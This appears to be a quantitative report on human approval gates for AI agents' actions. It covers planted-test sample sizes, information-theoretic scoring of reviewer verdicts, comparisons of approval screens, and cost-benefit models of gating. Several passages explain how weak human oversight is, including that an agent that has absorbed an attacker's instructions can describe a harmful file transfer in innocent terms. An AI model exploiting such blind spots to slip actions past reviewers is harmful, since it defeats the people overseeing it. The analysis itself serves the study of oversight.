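Approving a single command takes less work than reviewing a finished program, and these participants had to repair the defect as well as notice it. If recognising the defect had been enough, the 4 people who failed at the last stage would also have succeeded, and the catch rate would have been 32 of 71, or 45%. The other failures could happen at any approval step where the danger isn't visible in the prompt.

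### How many tests a team needs

A team that wants to measure its own reviewers' catch rate might start by planting 20 bad actions. If reviewers catch 3 of them, the estimate is 15%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 38%. The team could conclude that its reviewers miss most bad actions, but it would need a larger test to estimate the catch rate precisely.

If the team will accept a margin of error of h on each side, it needs n = 1.96² × d(1 − d)/h² tests, which follows from rearranging the formula for the standard error.

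| Margin of error | Tests if d is about 13.6% | Tests if d is about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 46 | 97 |
| ±5 points | 181 | 385 |
| ±2 points | 1,129 | 2,401 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many tests. The same calculation applies to f when the team plants good actions.

A perfect score can be misleading, because a reviewer who misses one bad action in ten still has a 12% chance of catching 20 out of 20. To be reasonably confident that a reviewer catches at least 95% of bad actions, a team would need to see 59 catches in a row, since a reviewer who catches exactly 95% would manage that only about one time in twenty.

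Comparisons are more expensive than single estimates. Suppose a team redesigns its approval prompt and wants to know whether the catch rate has gone from d₁ to d₂. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, each version of the prompt needs roughly

7.85 × [d₁(1 − d₁) + d₂(1 − d₂)]/(d₁ − d₂)²

tests. A drop as large as Anthropic's, from 17% to 5%, needs about 103 tests per group. An improvement from 60% to 70% needs about 350.

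These figures assume that the tests are independent, as they would be if each person took only one. A team learns less from twenty tests of one reviewer than from one test of each of twenty reviewers, because a careless person tends to be careless repeatedly. If each reviewer takes m tests and one person's results have a correlation of ρ, dividing the total number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ gives the equivalent number of independent tests. With ten reviewers, 20 tests each and a correlation of 0.05, the 200 tests are equivalent to about 103 independent ones. Reusing the same planted action can also make the tests less informative, because people may learn to recognise it. Buser and colleagues could not rule out that familiarity explained part of the rise in scores at the airport they studied, even though it replaced at least 10% of its images every year.

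Planting more tests per day would produce an answer sooner, but it would also make bad actions more common. If 0.1% of real requests are bad and the team adds planted ones at a rate of 1%, reviewers see bad actions about eleven times as often. People find rare targets harder to detect, so the tests themselves may raise the catch rate. Airports plant tests partly for that reason. If a team stops testing after a month, its real catch rate will probably be lower than the one it measured.

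If 1% of prompts were tests, a developer who answers 100 prompts a day would get one test a day. Ten developers could complete 181 tests in about four working weeks, so measuring a team average is practical. Scoring individuals is much harder. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) advised airports to pool a lot of data and to use a large, representative set of threats. Buser and colleagues calculated how many tests are needed for a given reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. On average, a screener needed 125 tests in half a year for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9.

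Hsu and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching that would take a developer about ten months of work at one test a day. The number would differ for approvals of agents' actions, since it depends on how much reviewers vary, but a manager who disciplines someone for missing three planted commands in a month would be acting mostly on chance. Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against punitive use of these tests. They also leave open whether the tests predict how reviewers respond to unusual cases in real work. Airports can check this by having someone try to smuggle a real knife through security. The nearest equivalent for an agent would be to hide malicious instructions in a document, let the agent propose the harmful action itself, and see which reviewers stop it.

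## How many bits of information does an approval carry?

A planted test measures a reviewer's catch rate and false-rejection rate, but it can be awkward to compare reviewers on two rates. One reviewer might catch 76% of bad actions and reject 14% of good ones, while another catches 45% and rejects 8%. Information theory, which Claude Shannon set out in 1948 to study communication, combines both rates with the share of actions that are bad into one number, measured in bits. Researchers have applied it to medical tests since 1971. An approval gate has the same structure as a medical test, with bad actions corresponding to sick patients and rejections to positive results.

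### Surprise and uncertainty

*A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* (Benish, 2020) builds the theory up from "surprisal", which is −log₂ p bits for an event with probability p. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, an event with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits, and a certain event has none. If 1% of an agent's actions are bad, learning that a given action is bad provides 6.64 bits, while learning that it is good provides 0.0145 bits.

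Entropy is the average surprisal, and it measures how uncertain someone is before learning the answer. For a question with two possible answers, one of which has probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If the chance p that a decision is bad is 50%, the uncertainty about whether it is good or bad is 1 bit, the maximum for a question with two answers. If p is 1%, the uncertainty is 0.081 bits, because always guessing "good" would be right 99 times in 100.

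Mutual information is the average amount by which a verdict reduces this entropy. The invented reviewer from the start reviewed 1,000 actions, 10 of them bad, so the entropy for each action is 0.081 bits before the verdict. After an approval, only 0.4% of actions are bad, and the entropy falls to 0.0385 bits. After a rejection, 23% are bad, and the entropy rises to 0.779 bits because a rejected action could quite easily be good or bad. Approvals make up 97.4% of the verdicts and rejections 2.6%, so the average entropy after a verdict is 0.058 bits. The mutual information is 0.081 − 0.058, or 0.023 bits, which is about 29% of the original entropy.

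It may seem odd that a rejection leaves more uncertainty than there was before. Benish gives the example of a screening test that raises a patient's chance of disease from 0.5% to 50%. The doctor is less sure of the diagnosis afterwards but has learned a great deal. To measure the information in a single result, Benish therefore looks at how far it moves the probabilities. If a verdict changes the chance that an action is bad from π to q, it carries

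q log₂(q/π) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − π))

bits. One rejection from the invented reviewer carries about 0.765 bits, and one approval carries about 0.003. Averaged over all the verdicts, this comes to the same 0.023 bits, but 86% of it comes from the 26 rejections. When bad actions are rare, an approval mostly confirms what anyone would have assumed.

### The most that a verdict can carry

The mutual information can also be calculated directly from the rates:

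I = H(r) − [πH(d) + (1 − π)H(f)]

H(r) is the entropy of the verdict, where r is the rejection rate. The part in square brackets is how unpredictable the verdict remains once we know whether the action is good or bad. This remaining unpredictability is the reviewer's inconsistency, which carries no information about the action.

Since the bracketed term can't be negative, a verdict never carries more than H(r), so the approval rate sets only an upper limit on the information. At the 3% rejection rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, that limit is 0.19 bits, less than a fifth of what a coin toss yields. For plans, which users reject 39% of the time, it is 0.96 bits.

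Actual reviewers can fall far below this ceiling. If d equals f, both equal r, and the formula becomes H(r) − H(r), which is zero. The three reviewers compared earlier all rejected 3% of a million actions, so each has a ceiling of 0.19 bits per verdict. The flawless reviewer reaches it, and the random one provides no information. The weak one, with a catch rate of 13.6% and a base rate of 0.1%, provides about 0.00015 bits per verdict, or one bit per 6,500 or so verdicts.

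### Four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better approval screens lead to better verdicts. Their 80 unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each made two practice decisions and then 12 real ones, which gave 960 decisions in all. The requests came from three kinds of work (email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement), and some followed workflows of up to 12 steps. Each of four screens had 20 volunteers:

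- a plain prompt with a short description of the action;
- the same with the exact details of the tool call;
- a chronological log of everything the agent had done, along with the user's original instructions;
- the "Cumulative Consent Ledger", which contained the same facts as the log but connected them.

In the invoice case, the ledger showed the user's restriction at the top and, just above the buttons, a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The ledger did not flag this as a violation, so the volunteer still had to compare the statement with the restriction.

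The last two columns below apply the formula to the counts; Hossain and colleagues did not calculate bits themselves.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Bits if half are unsafe | Bits if 1% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s | 0.13 | 0.0068 |
| Exact details | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s | 0.19 | 0.0094 |
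| Chronological log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s | 0.24 | 0.0116 |
| Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s | 0.30 | 0.0137 |

For the plain prompt, volunteers rejected 26.7% of all requests, so H(r) is 0.837 bits. H(d) is 0.993 bits and H(f) is 0.414 bits. Half the requests were unsafe, so the two count equally and average 0.703 bits. Subtracting that average from H(r) leaves 0.13 bits.

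Approvals of unsafe requests fell by more than half from the plain prompt to the ledger, mostly because reviewers had more facts. Reviewers also became a little more likely to reject legitimate requests. Even accounting for this, the number of bits more than doubled, but so did the time reviewers spent, so the ledger and the plain prompt yielded about the same amount of information per second of attention.

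The ledger's advantage over the log is much less certain. After adjusting for the type of work, the length of the workflow and other differences, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval (the range with a 95% probability of containing the true difference, given their model) runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The gap between 0.24 and 0.30 bits is just as uncertain. The evidence that the ledger saves time is a bit stronger. The estimated saving is 5.4 seconds per decision, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

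Estimates of bits from a small test tend to be slightly too high, because chance differences between d and f look like information. In a test with 20 bad and 20 good actions, a reviewer who tossed a coin for every verdict would seem to provide about 0.018 bits on average. For 240 decisions, the number made with each of these screens, the excess is only about 0.003 bits.

### The same reviewers when bad actions are rare

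Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which is close to the mix at which the volunteers' decisions would carry the most information. A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry across all possible base rates. For volunteers with the plain prompt, the capacity is about 0.134 bits, at a base rate of around 46%, and their decisions in the experiment carried 0.133 bits.

At a base rate of 1%, the same catch and false-rejection rates give 0.0068 bits for the plain prompt and 0.0137 for the ledger. Part of the fall is unavoidable because there are only 0.081 bits of uncertainty to remove. But the reviewers also remove a smaller share of that uncertainty, 8% instead of 13% with the plain prompt and 17% instead of 30% with the ledger. Reviewers using the ledger would reject about 148 of every 1,000 actions, and 140 of those would be good. Similarly, the verdicts of participants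 in Yan's study who had to allow or deny every action themselves provided about 0.26 bits at the study's base rate of 39%, but would provide about 0.015 at 1%.

These calculations assume that the catch rate d and the false-rejection rate f stay the same when bad actions become rare, but both would probably fall as reviewers got used to approving. The lower catch rate would further reduce the number of bits, and the lower false-rejection rate would offset some of that loss.

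The share of uncertainty removed has a longer history in computer security. *An Information-Theoretic Measure of Intrusion Detection Capability*, by Gu, Fogla and colleagues, proposed it for rating software that raises an alarm when someone breaks into a network. In one of the paper's examples, one event in 100,000 is an intrusion, and the software misses 10% of intrusions and raises false alarms on 10% of normal events. Its alarms remove 14% of the uncertainty about whether an event is an intrusion. Cutting the misses to 1% raises this to 18%, while cutting the false alarms to 1% raises it to 31%, because normal events are so much more common.

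Approval gates are a little different because human reviewers miss far more than 10% of bad actions. With the plain prompt at a base rate of 1%, lowering the false-rejection rate by about four percentage points, from 8.3% to 4.2%, would raise the information from 0.0068 to 0.0107 bits. Raising the catch rate by the same amount would raise it only to 0.0081 bits, so Gu and colleagues' advice holds per percentage point. But a reviewer who misses 55% of bad actions could improve the catch rate by much more than four points, and halving the misses would raise the information to 0.0175 bits.

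Reviewing fewer actions lowers the average amount of information that verdicts provide per action. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) models delegated AI work as a channel in which an organisation can review only some of the tasks. If a gate sends a reviewer one action in ten, chosen at random, the verdicts provide on average a tenth as many bits per action as they would if every action were reviewed.

### How far one verdict moves the odds

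The number of bits is an average over many verdicts. A likelihood ratio is easier to use for updating on a single verdict. It applies to the odds, which are the chance that an action is bad divided by the chance that it is good. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. A rejection multiplies the odds by d/f, and an approval multiplies them by (1 − d)/(1 − f). Neither factor depends on the base rate.

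In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, a rejection multiplied the odds by 5.4 with both the plain prompt and the ledger. An approval multiplied them by 0.60 with the plain prompt, 0.48 with the exact details, 0.37 with the log and 0.28 with the ledger. The richer screens made an approval more reassuring but left a rejection about as strong a warning as before. In Yan's study, a rejection multiplied the odds by about 10 and an approval by 0.43.

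For people who approve coding commands, the best available estimate of the catch rate is the 13.6% that Anthropic measured in its planted test. Anthropic did not publish the testers' false-rejection rate, f, but Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts. If nearly all of those rejections fall on good commands, f is about 3%. A rejection would then multiply the odds of danger by about 4.5, and an approval by about 0.89. If a command started with a 1% chance of being dangerous, a rejection would raise that to 4.4% and an approval would lower it to 0.89%. This is only an illustration, because the catch rate comes from paid testers in a prepared environment and the rejection rate comes from ordinary users at work.

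The figure for rejections depends heavily on the borrowed 3% false-rejection rate. If the testers rejected 1% of good commands, a rejection would multiply the odds of danger by 13.6, and if they rejected 10%, by only 1.4. The figure for approvals hardly depends on that rate. With a catch rate of 13.6%, an approval would multiply the odds by 0.864 even if the testers never rejected a good command, so it can't lower them by more than about 14%.

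Likelihood ratios from independent verdicts multiply. If each approval has a ratio of 0.89, six people would have to approve the same command, without influencing one another or sharing blind spots, to halve the odds that it is dangerous.

### What a reviewer can learn from a summary

In the invoice example, the plain request to send report.csv looks the same whether the file contains summary totals or raw invoice rows. A reviewer who knows nothing else can't tell the two cases apart, however much time or care they take, so d equals f for requests of this kind and the verdict carries zero bits.

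This is a simple case of the data-processing inequality, a theorem which states that processing a signal can't increase the information it contains about its source. At an approval gate, the screen depends on the action, and the verdict depends on the screen and on whatever the reviewer already knows. If X is whether the action is bad, S is what the screen shows, K is the reviewer's own knowledge and V is the verdict, then

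I(X; V) ≤ I(X; S, K)

If the reviewer knows nothing else relevant to the action, the limit becomes I(X; S), the information the screen alone provides about X. In principle, a program that read the same screen could then do at least as well as the reviewer. To add information beyond what is on the screen, the reviewer must either already know something relevant, such as that the auditor received the totals yesterday, or look for more information, for example by opening the file.

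The limit is lowest when the agent writes its own summary. An agent that has picked up an attacker's instructions may describe the transfer of raw rows in the same words an honest agent would use for the totals. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a person in the loop is a real solution only if they can "independently see into the loop", and they complain that current agents show their processing on their own terms. Hossain and colleagues' ledger doesn't rely on the agent's account, because a separate recorder logs the calls the agent makes. But in a test without human participants, the program that finds the ledger's connections raised an alert for only 107 of 120 violations, and a reviewer might never see the evidence for the other 13.

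Showing reviewers the right information makes a good verdict possible but doesn't guarantee one. The log and the ledger held identical facts, so the inequality sets the same limit for both. Those facts were presumably enough to settle every case, which would put the limit at 1 bit when half the requests are unsafe. Volunteers got 0.24 bits from the log and 0.30 from the ledger. If that difference is real, the ledger helped because people read imperfectly and its arrangement let them use more of the same information.

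Giving reviewers a better display doesn't always make them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With a long display of the agent's steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that mattered. A new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

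Some information is also lost at the last step, when the reviewer turns an opinion into a yes or a no. Benish gives the example of a test with a continuous result, such as a blood test, in which sick patients score one standard deviation higher than healthy ones on average and 20% of patients are sick. The exact score provides 0.106 bits. Reporting only "positive" or "negative", with the best possible cutoff, provides 0.071 bits, a third less. Similarly, a reviewer who is certain and one who is 60% sure both click the same approval button. Asking for a confidence rating might recover some of this information, though perhaps not much, because programmers who missed a silent defect in their agent's code were nearly as confident as those who fixed it.

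### What bits leave out

*Fifty years of Shannon information theory* traces the medical use of these measures to a 1971 paper by Good and Card. They wanted to choose the tests that would benefit patients most after costs, but because those benefits and costs are hard to estimate, they suggested several substitutes, including mutual information. Gu and colleagues make a similar case for computer security, where they consider estimates of damage too subjective for an objective comparison.

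Because this measure leaves out the consequences of errors, each error affects it only through its probability. As Benish notes, learning that a patient with a 50–50 chance of survival has died provides as much information as learning that a coin came up heads. Likewise, a reviewer who catches misspelled file names can provide as many bits as one who catches commands that would wipe a database.

The measure also doesn't distinguish between approving bad actions and rejecting good ones. With the plain prompt, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests and rejected 8.3% of legitimate ones, which provided 0.13 bits. If those two rates were swapped, the reviewers would be stricter but would still provide 0.13 bits. A hospital would probably prefer the stricter reviewers, and a busy programmer the actual ones. Even a reviewer who approved every bad action and rejected every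 good one would get a perfect score, since anyone who knew this could reverse the verdicts. Gu and colleagues set their measure to zero when a detector does worse than chance. That is sensible for an approval gate too, because the software carries out the verdict as given.

A signal can also be informative without affecting what anyone should do. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, combined an AI model's readings of 500 chest X-rays for five conditions with those of five radiologists. On average, the radiologists' answers improved the model's predictions by about 0.56 bits per image. When they treated false alarms and misses as equally bad, answers that improved the prediction for an image more also tended to be more useful for the decision, in all 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. When they counted a false alarm as five times as bad as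 a miss, this pattern disappeared, and in 18 of the 25 combinations the radiologist's answer never changed the best decision. Even among the images where radiologist and model disagreed most, the model's original decision was still the best 97% of the time.

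## When is an approval worth more than it costs?

A company deciding whether to keep an approval gate needs to know what mistakes cost, which mutual information doesn't measure. Value-of-information theory includes these costs. It values a signal by how much better a person does, on average, when they see it before choosing.

### The value of a signal

Suppose someone has to choose an action a, and the payoff u(a, ω) depends on something they don't know, ω. If they can see a signal S first, its value is

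VOI(S) = E[maxₐ E[u(a, ω) | S]] − maxₐ E[u(a, ω)]

The first term is the average payoff for someone who sees the signal and then makes the best choice. The second is the average payoff for someone who makes the best choice without seeing it. Raiffa and Schlaifer called the difference between them the expected value of sample information in 1961. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard treated it as the most a decision-maker should pay for the information.

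*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. Getting caught in the rain without one loses 100 points, carrying one on a dry day loses 50, and the other two outcomes lose nothing. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella at home loses 30 points on average and taking it loses 35, so leaving it is better. Suppose a forecast puts the chance of rain at 60% on a quarter of days and at 20% on the rest. Someone who takes the umbrella only on the 60% days loses 20 points on average instead of 30, so the forecast is worth 10 points.

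A forecast that could only move the chance of rain to 28% or 32% would be worth nothing, because leaving the umbrella at home is the better choice whenever the chance is below a third. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) proves the general rule that information has value only if it sometimes rules out a choice that was among the best beforehand.

A signal's value is never negative for someone who can ignore it, because they can always make the choice they would have made without it. Janina Hosiasson published a proof of this in 1931. The proof assumes that the signal is free and that the person uses it correctly.

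Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) note in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that a signal's value equals its mutual information when the task is to state a probability and the score is logarithmic. At a gate, the choice is between running an action and stopping it, so value and mutual information can rank reviewers differently.

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) defines one experiment as more informative than another if it can achieve everything the other can, whatever the decision and its payoffs. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) shows that when there are only two possible states, such as good and bad, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error. For one reviewer to be better than another for every decision, that reviewer's rejections must raise the odds that an action is bad by at least as much as the other's do, and their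 approvals must lower those odds by at least as much.

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the screen with exact details passes this test against the plain prompt. Its approvals lowered the odds more, and its rejections multiplied them by 5.7 rather than 5.4. The ledger carried more bits than the screen with exact details but fails the test against it, because the ledger's rejections multiplied the odds by only about 5.4. If a decision needed the odds to rise by a factor of 5.5, only the screen with exact details would help. The differences between these rejection figures are far too small to establish with 120 decisions of each kind, but they illustrate how a design that carries more bits can be worth less for a particular decision.

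### Verdicts that nobody can ignore

The harness carries out the reviewer's verdict whether or not that is the best choice. To find what this is worth, compare the gate with letting every action run. Each rejection of a bad action (a share πd of all actions) avoids a harm L, each rejection of a good one (a share (1 − π)f) loses a benefit B, and every review costs c. The gate's net value per action is therefore

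G = πdL − (1 − π)fB − c

Requiring approval can do more harm than good even if reviews cost nothing. Amin and colleagues divide the effect of AI advice into the value it would have if people used it perfectly and a penalty for the way they actually use it. The same division applies to a human verdict that software carries out. A verdict used perfectly can't have negative value, so any harm comes from the penalty for obeying it automatically.

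A reviewer would create no such penalty if they knew L and B and rejected an action only when its expected harm exceeded its expected benefit. Real reviewers rarely know what a mistake would cost the company, and they may also reject a command because they don't recognise it or are in a bad mood.

In the formula, B is only the value lost in a minute's delay if the user can approve a slightly different request a minute later. L doesn't count if the agent finds a workaround or if an automated check would have stopped the action anyway. The complementary information value includes only what the human adds.

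### A worked example

In this invented example, a bad action does $10,000 of harm, stopping a good one loses $20, and a review costs $0.50, which is 30 seconds of work at $60 an hour. The catch rate d is 13.6%, which Anthropic measured with planted commands. For the false-rejection rate f, the example uses Claude Code users' overall rejection rate of 3%.

| Base rate π | Harm avoided | Benefit lost | Review cost | Net value per action |
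|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.14 | $0.60 | $0.50 | −$0.96 |
| 0.05% | $0.68 | $0.60 | $0.50 | −$0.42 |
| 0.1% | $1.36 | $0.60 | $0.50 | +$0.26 |
| 1% | $13.60 | $0.59 | $0.50 | +$12.51 |

Setting G to zero gives the break-even point:

π = (fB + c)/(dL + fB) = 1.10/1,360.60 ≈ 0.081%

The approval gate is worth its cost if more than about one action in 1,240 is bad. With a perfect reviewer, the threshold would be one in 20,000.

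At a base rate of 0.01%, an ideal decision-maker would run the action even after a rejection. The rejection raises the chance that the action is bad to about 0.045%, so running it risks $4.53 of expected harm for almost $20 of expected benefit. Stopping it makes sense only if that chance is above B/(L + B), about 0.2%. The best choice is the same after either verdict, so the verdict has no informational value. The review still costs $0.50 per action, and obeying rejections that an ideal decision-maker would ignore loses another $0.46, for a total loss of $0.96 per action from the gate.

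A rejection changes the best choice only once the base rate reaches about 0.044%. Between that rate and 0.081%, the verdict has some value, but less than the review costs.

A large positive G can be misleading. With a base rate of 1%, the gate gains $12.51 per action compared with no gate. But 0.86% of all proposed actions would still be bad ones that the reviewer approved, and the company would lose an average of $67.69 per proposed action, so it would do better to block every action. Blocking everything beats running everything once the base rate exceeds about 0.2%. The gate beats both only when the base rate is between 0.081% and 0.218%, and even then it gains at most about $1.62 per action over the better alternative.

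If the catch rate fell to 5%, the rate among Anthropic's testers who had already answered at least 50 prompts, and the other numbers stayed the same, the range would disappear. Either running everything or blocking everything would always be better than using the gate.

A more informative screen can also make a gate worse. With the catch rates from Hossain and colleagues' experiment, these values of L and B, and a base rate of 0.01%, a gate with the plain prompt loses $1.22 per action before the cost of review. A gate that shows exact details loses $1.43, because reviewers who saw them rejected more good actions as well as more bad ones. Someone free to ignore the verdict would never be worse off with the more informative screen.

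### When a little information is worth nothing

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the marginal value of information is zero when you have none. Chade and Schlee restate and extend the theorem in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (2001). If the information is ever useful, its value must later rise more steeply, so returns increase over some range. A buyer who pays a constant price per unit will therefore never buy only a tiny amount.

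Radner and Stiglitz assumed that there are finitely many possible states and signals, and that the probability of each signal changes smoothly as θ rises from zero. They also assumed that the best decision after each signal changes continuously with θ, starting from the decision the person would make with no information. At θ = 0, the signals carry no information, so the best decision is the same after every signal.

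Near θ = 0, the person does almost the same thing whatever the signal. Slightly more accurate signals change how likely each signal is in a given state, but the probabilities still add up to one. If the action is the same for every signal, so is the payoff in that state, and the changes in probability don't affect the expected payoff. Any gain has to come from changing the action, and weak signals justify only negligible changes.

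An approval verdict meets these conditions if information is measured by the reviewer's accuracy and the decision-maker clearly prefers one option beforehand. In the worked example with a base rate of 0.1%, suppose the reviewer starts by rejecting 3% of good and bad actions alike. Raising the catch rate has no value for an ideal decision-maker until it reaches almost 6%, because until then a rejection is too weak as evidence to justify stopping an action. After that, each additional percentage point is worth $0.10 per action, so the catch rate has to reach 11% to cover the $0.50 cost of review.

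With a binding gate, by contrast, each extra percentage point in the catch rate is worth $0.10 from the start, because the harness blocks every action the reviewer rejects. But at a 3% catch rate, the gate loses $0.80 per action, so the first improvements only reduce the loss. A company with such a poor reviewer would save more by removing the gate than by training the reviewer a little.

Economists have since narrowed down when the theorem applies. In one of Chade and Schlee's counterexamples, a person is initially indifferent between the options, so even slight evidence is enough to decide between them. For the gate, this happens at a base rate of about 0.2%, where running every action and blocking every action are equally good. De Lara and Gilotte (2007) showed in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* that the slope is zero, whatever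 the person's preferences, if the average change in beliefs shrinks faster than θ as θ approaches zero.

The theorem also fails for some signals that are rare but strong. De Lara and Gossner consider someone who watches for an event that is more common in one state than another. Watching for longer makes the person more likely to see the event, but a single sighting is equally persuasive however long it took. If one sighting is enough to change the decision, the first minute of watching has value. Reviewing a random sample of an agent's actions works similarly. If the reviewer is equally accurate however many actions they review, reviewing 1% of the actions provides 1% of the value of reviewing them all, so Radner and Stiglitz's result is not a reason to avoid small samples.

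Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, replies that the result depends on how one measures information. He uses measures of how far a signal moves beliefs on average, such as mutual information, and assumes that the decision-maker gets the most useful signal of each size. The first bit of information then always has value, and each further bit is worth no more than the one before. If the decision-maker gets the least useful signal of each size instead, the first bit is almost always worthless.

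At a gate, verdicts that provide the same amount of information can differ in value. In the example with a base rate of 0.1%, a reviewer who catches 6% of bad actions and rejects 3% of good ones provides about 0.000017 bits per verdict, worth less than a tenth of a cent. A reviewer who catches only 0.17% of bad actions but never rejects a good one provides about the same number of bits, worth about 1.7 cents. Both values are far below the 50 cents a review costs, but a reviewer who can add only a little information is still more useful if they reject only when very sure.

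### Uncertain base rates

Few companies know their base rate, π, which the formula requires. Because G is linear in π, a company that only wants to know whether the gate is better than running every action without approval can use its average estimate of π, weighted by probability. Suppose there is a 90% chance that π is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 1%. The average is 0.109%, so the expected gain from the gate is about $0.38 per action, even though there is a 90% chance that it loses $0.96 per action.

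Finding out the base rate would be worth much more. If it were 1%, the company could block these actions and avoid an average loss of $80.20 on each. A 10% chance of that is worth about $8.02 per action, about 20 times the gate's expected gain. The probabilities are invented, but the example suggests that a company with a very uncertain base rate should audit a sample of past actions before it spends much on reviewing new ones.

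A more cautious company might judge each option by its worst case. With base rates between 0.01% and 1%, the worst case is a loss of $80.20 per action without the gate and $67.69 with it, so this company would block everything. Whitmeyer's result also holds for such decision-makers. They don't have increasing returns if they get the most useful signals.

### Extreme and irreversible losses

A single average for L hides large differences between bad actions. Anthropic rates the harm done in Claude Code sessions from 0 to 10, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, a Chinese news report. Overwriting a temporary file, which is easy to undo, scores 0. Deleting records from a live database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scores 10.

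The catch rate may differ just as much. Suppose that one bad action in 1,000 does $10 million of harm and the rest do $100 each, for an average of about $10,100 per bad action. If 0.1% of all actions are bad, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of the bad ones, but none of the disasters, avoids about one cent of harm per action reviewed. A reviewer with the same overall catch rate who catches every disaster avoids about $10. To calculate the gate's value, a company has to multiply the catch rate by the harm for each kind of action and average the results. It needs planted tests of the disasters to do this, since ordinary logs will contain very few.

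Expected value may also be the wrong standard if a single loss could bankrupt the company. People buy fire insurance even though the average customer pays more than they get back. A company could reasonably keep an approval gate that loses money on average for the same reason, though a gate that misses 86% of bad actions offers little protection.

Irreversible actions deserve more caution because waiting keeps both options open. A company can usually approve a wrongly rejected deletion the next day, but it may never recover files deleted by mistake. The formula can partly account for this with a smaller B. If rejecting a good action costs only $1 in delay, the break-even base rate in the worked example falls from 0.081% to 0.039%.

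### Deterrence

So far, we have assumed that the base rate is the same with and without a gate. But a gate may lower it, because an employee may be less likely to tell an agent to do something improper if a colleague has to approve it, and an attacker may choose a target that has no human reviewer. *On Value and Strategic Role of Information in Semi-Normalized Decisions* examines a related effect, in which publicly collecting information changes the decision-maker's prior judgements and therefore the value of the information.

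Even slight deterrence could matter more than the verdicts. If the gate reduced the base rate from 0.1% to 0.09%, its net value in the worked example would rise from $0.26 to about $1.12 per action. The gate might also raise the base rate, because developers might give an agent broader permissions if they expect someone to check what it does. At a base rate of 0.11%, the gate would lose about $0.60 per action. The approval log alone can't show which is happening, because it has no record of what people would have asked the agent to do without the gate.

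### Disagreement about harm

People can also disagree about which actions are bad, as with the assistant's call to the airport in Yan's study. In the worked example, relabeling one action from good to bad changes the result of rejecting it from a $20 loss to a $10,000 gain.

People who agree on what is harmful may still disagree about whether the gate is worth having, because they bear different costs. Suppose a bad action would cost the user $500 and customers whose data leaked the other $9,500. The user still bears the cost of reviews and false rejections. At a base rate of 0.1%, the gate saves everyone combined a net $0.26 per action but costs the user a net $1.03, so a user who considers only their own costs would turn it off.

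## What does the human add to what the agent and automated checks already know?

The worked example compared a human gate with running every action or blocking every action. Many agents now also have an automated reviewer, such as the classifier in Claude Code. Once a company has one, human verdicts are useful only for what they add to the automated reviewer's verdicts.

### Complementary information value

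Guo and colleagues define the value that a signal V adds to a set of decisions D as

ACIV(V; D) = R(D ∪ V) − R(D)

Here R is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker, who knows how each signal relates to the outcome and always makes the best choice. R(D) is the average payoff when they see only D, and R(D ∪ V) is the average payoff when they see both D and V. ACIV stands for "agent-complementary information value", where an "agent" can be a person, a program or a team of both. The definition relies on the idea that any information people use will eventually show up in their decisions.

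At an approval gate, V is the human's verdict, and its value depends on what we use as the baseline D. The agent's own decision is a poor baseline because it is the same for every action that reaches the gate: the agent proposed them all, good or bad. Measured against it, the human's complementary value is just the ordinary value of information. A classifier's verdicts differ between actions, so they can make some or all of the human's verdicts redundant.

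Guo and colleagues estimate ACIV from past cases. Each record needs the added signal, the baseline decision and the true outcome. The steps are:

1. Train one model to predict the outcome from the baseline decision alone, and another to predict it from the baseline decision and the added signal together.
2. For each case, use each model's predicted probabilities to choose the option with the highest expected payoff.
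3. Score both choices against what actually happened, and average the difference.

When the human and the classifier each give a yes-or-no verdict, the larger model consists of four proportions: the share of bad actions among those that both approved, both rejected, only the human rejected, or only the classifier rejected. A more complex signal, such as a written review, needs a machine-learning model. Guo and colleagues advise cross-validating that model to avoid overfitting and checking its calibration, because the second step treats its predictions as true probabilities.

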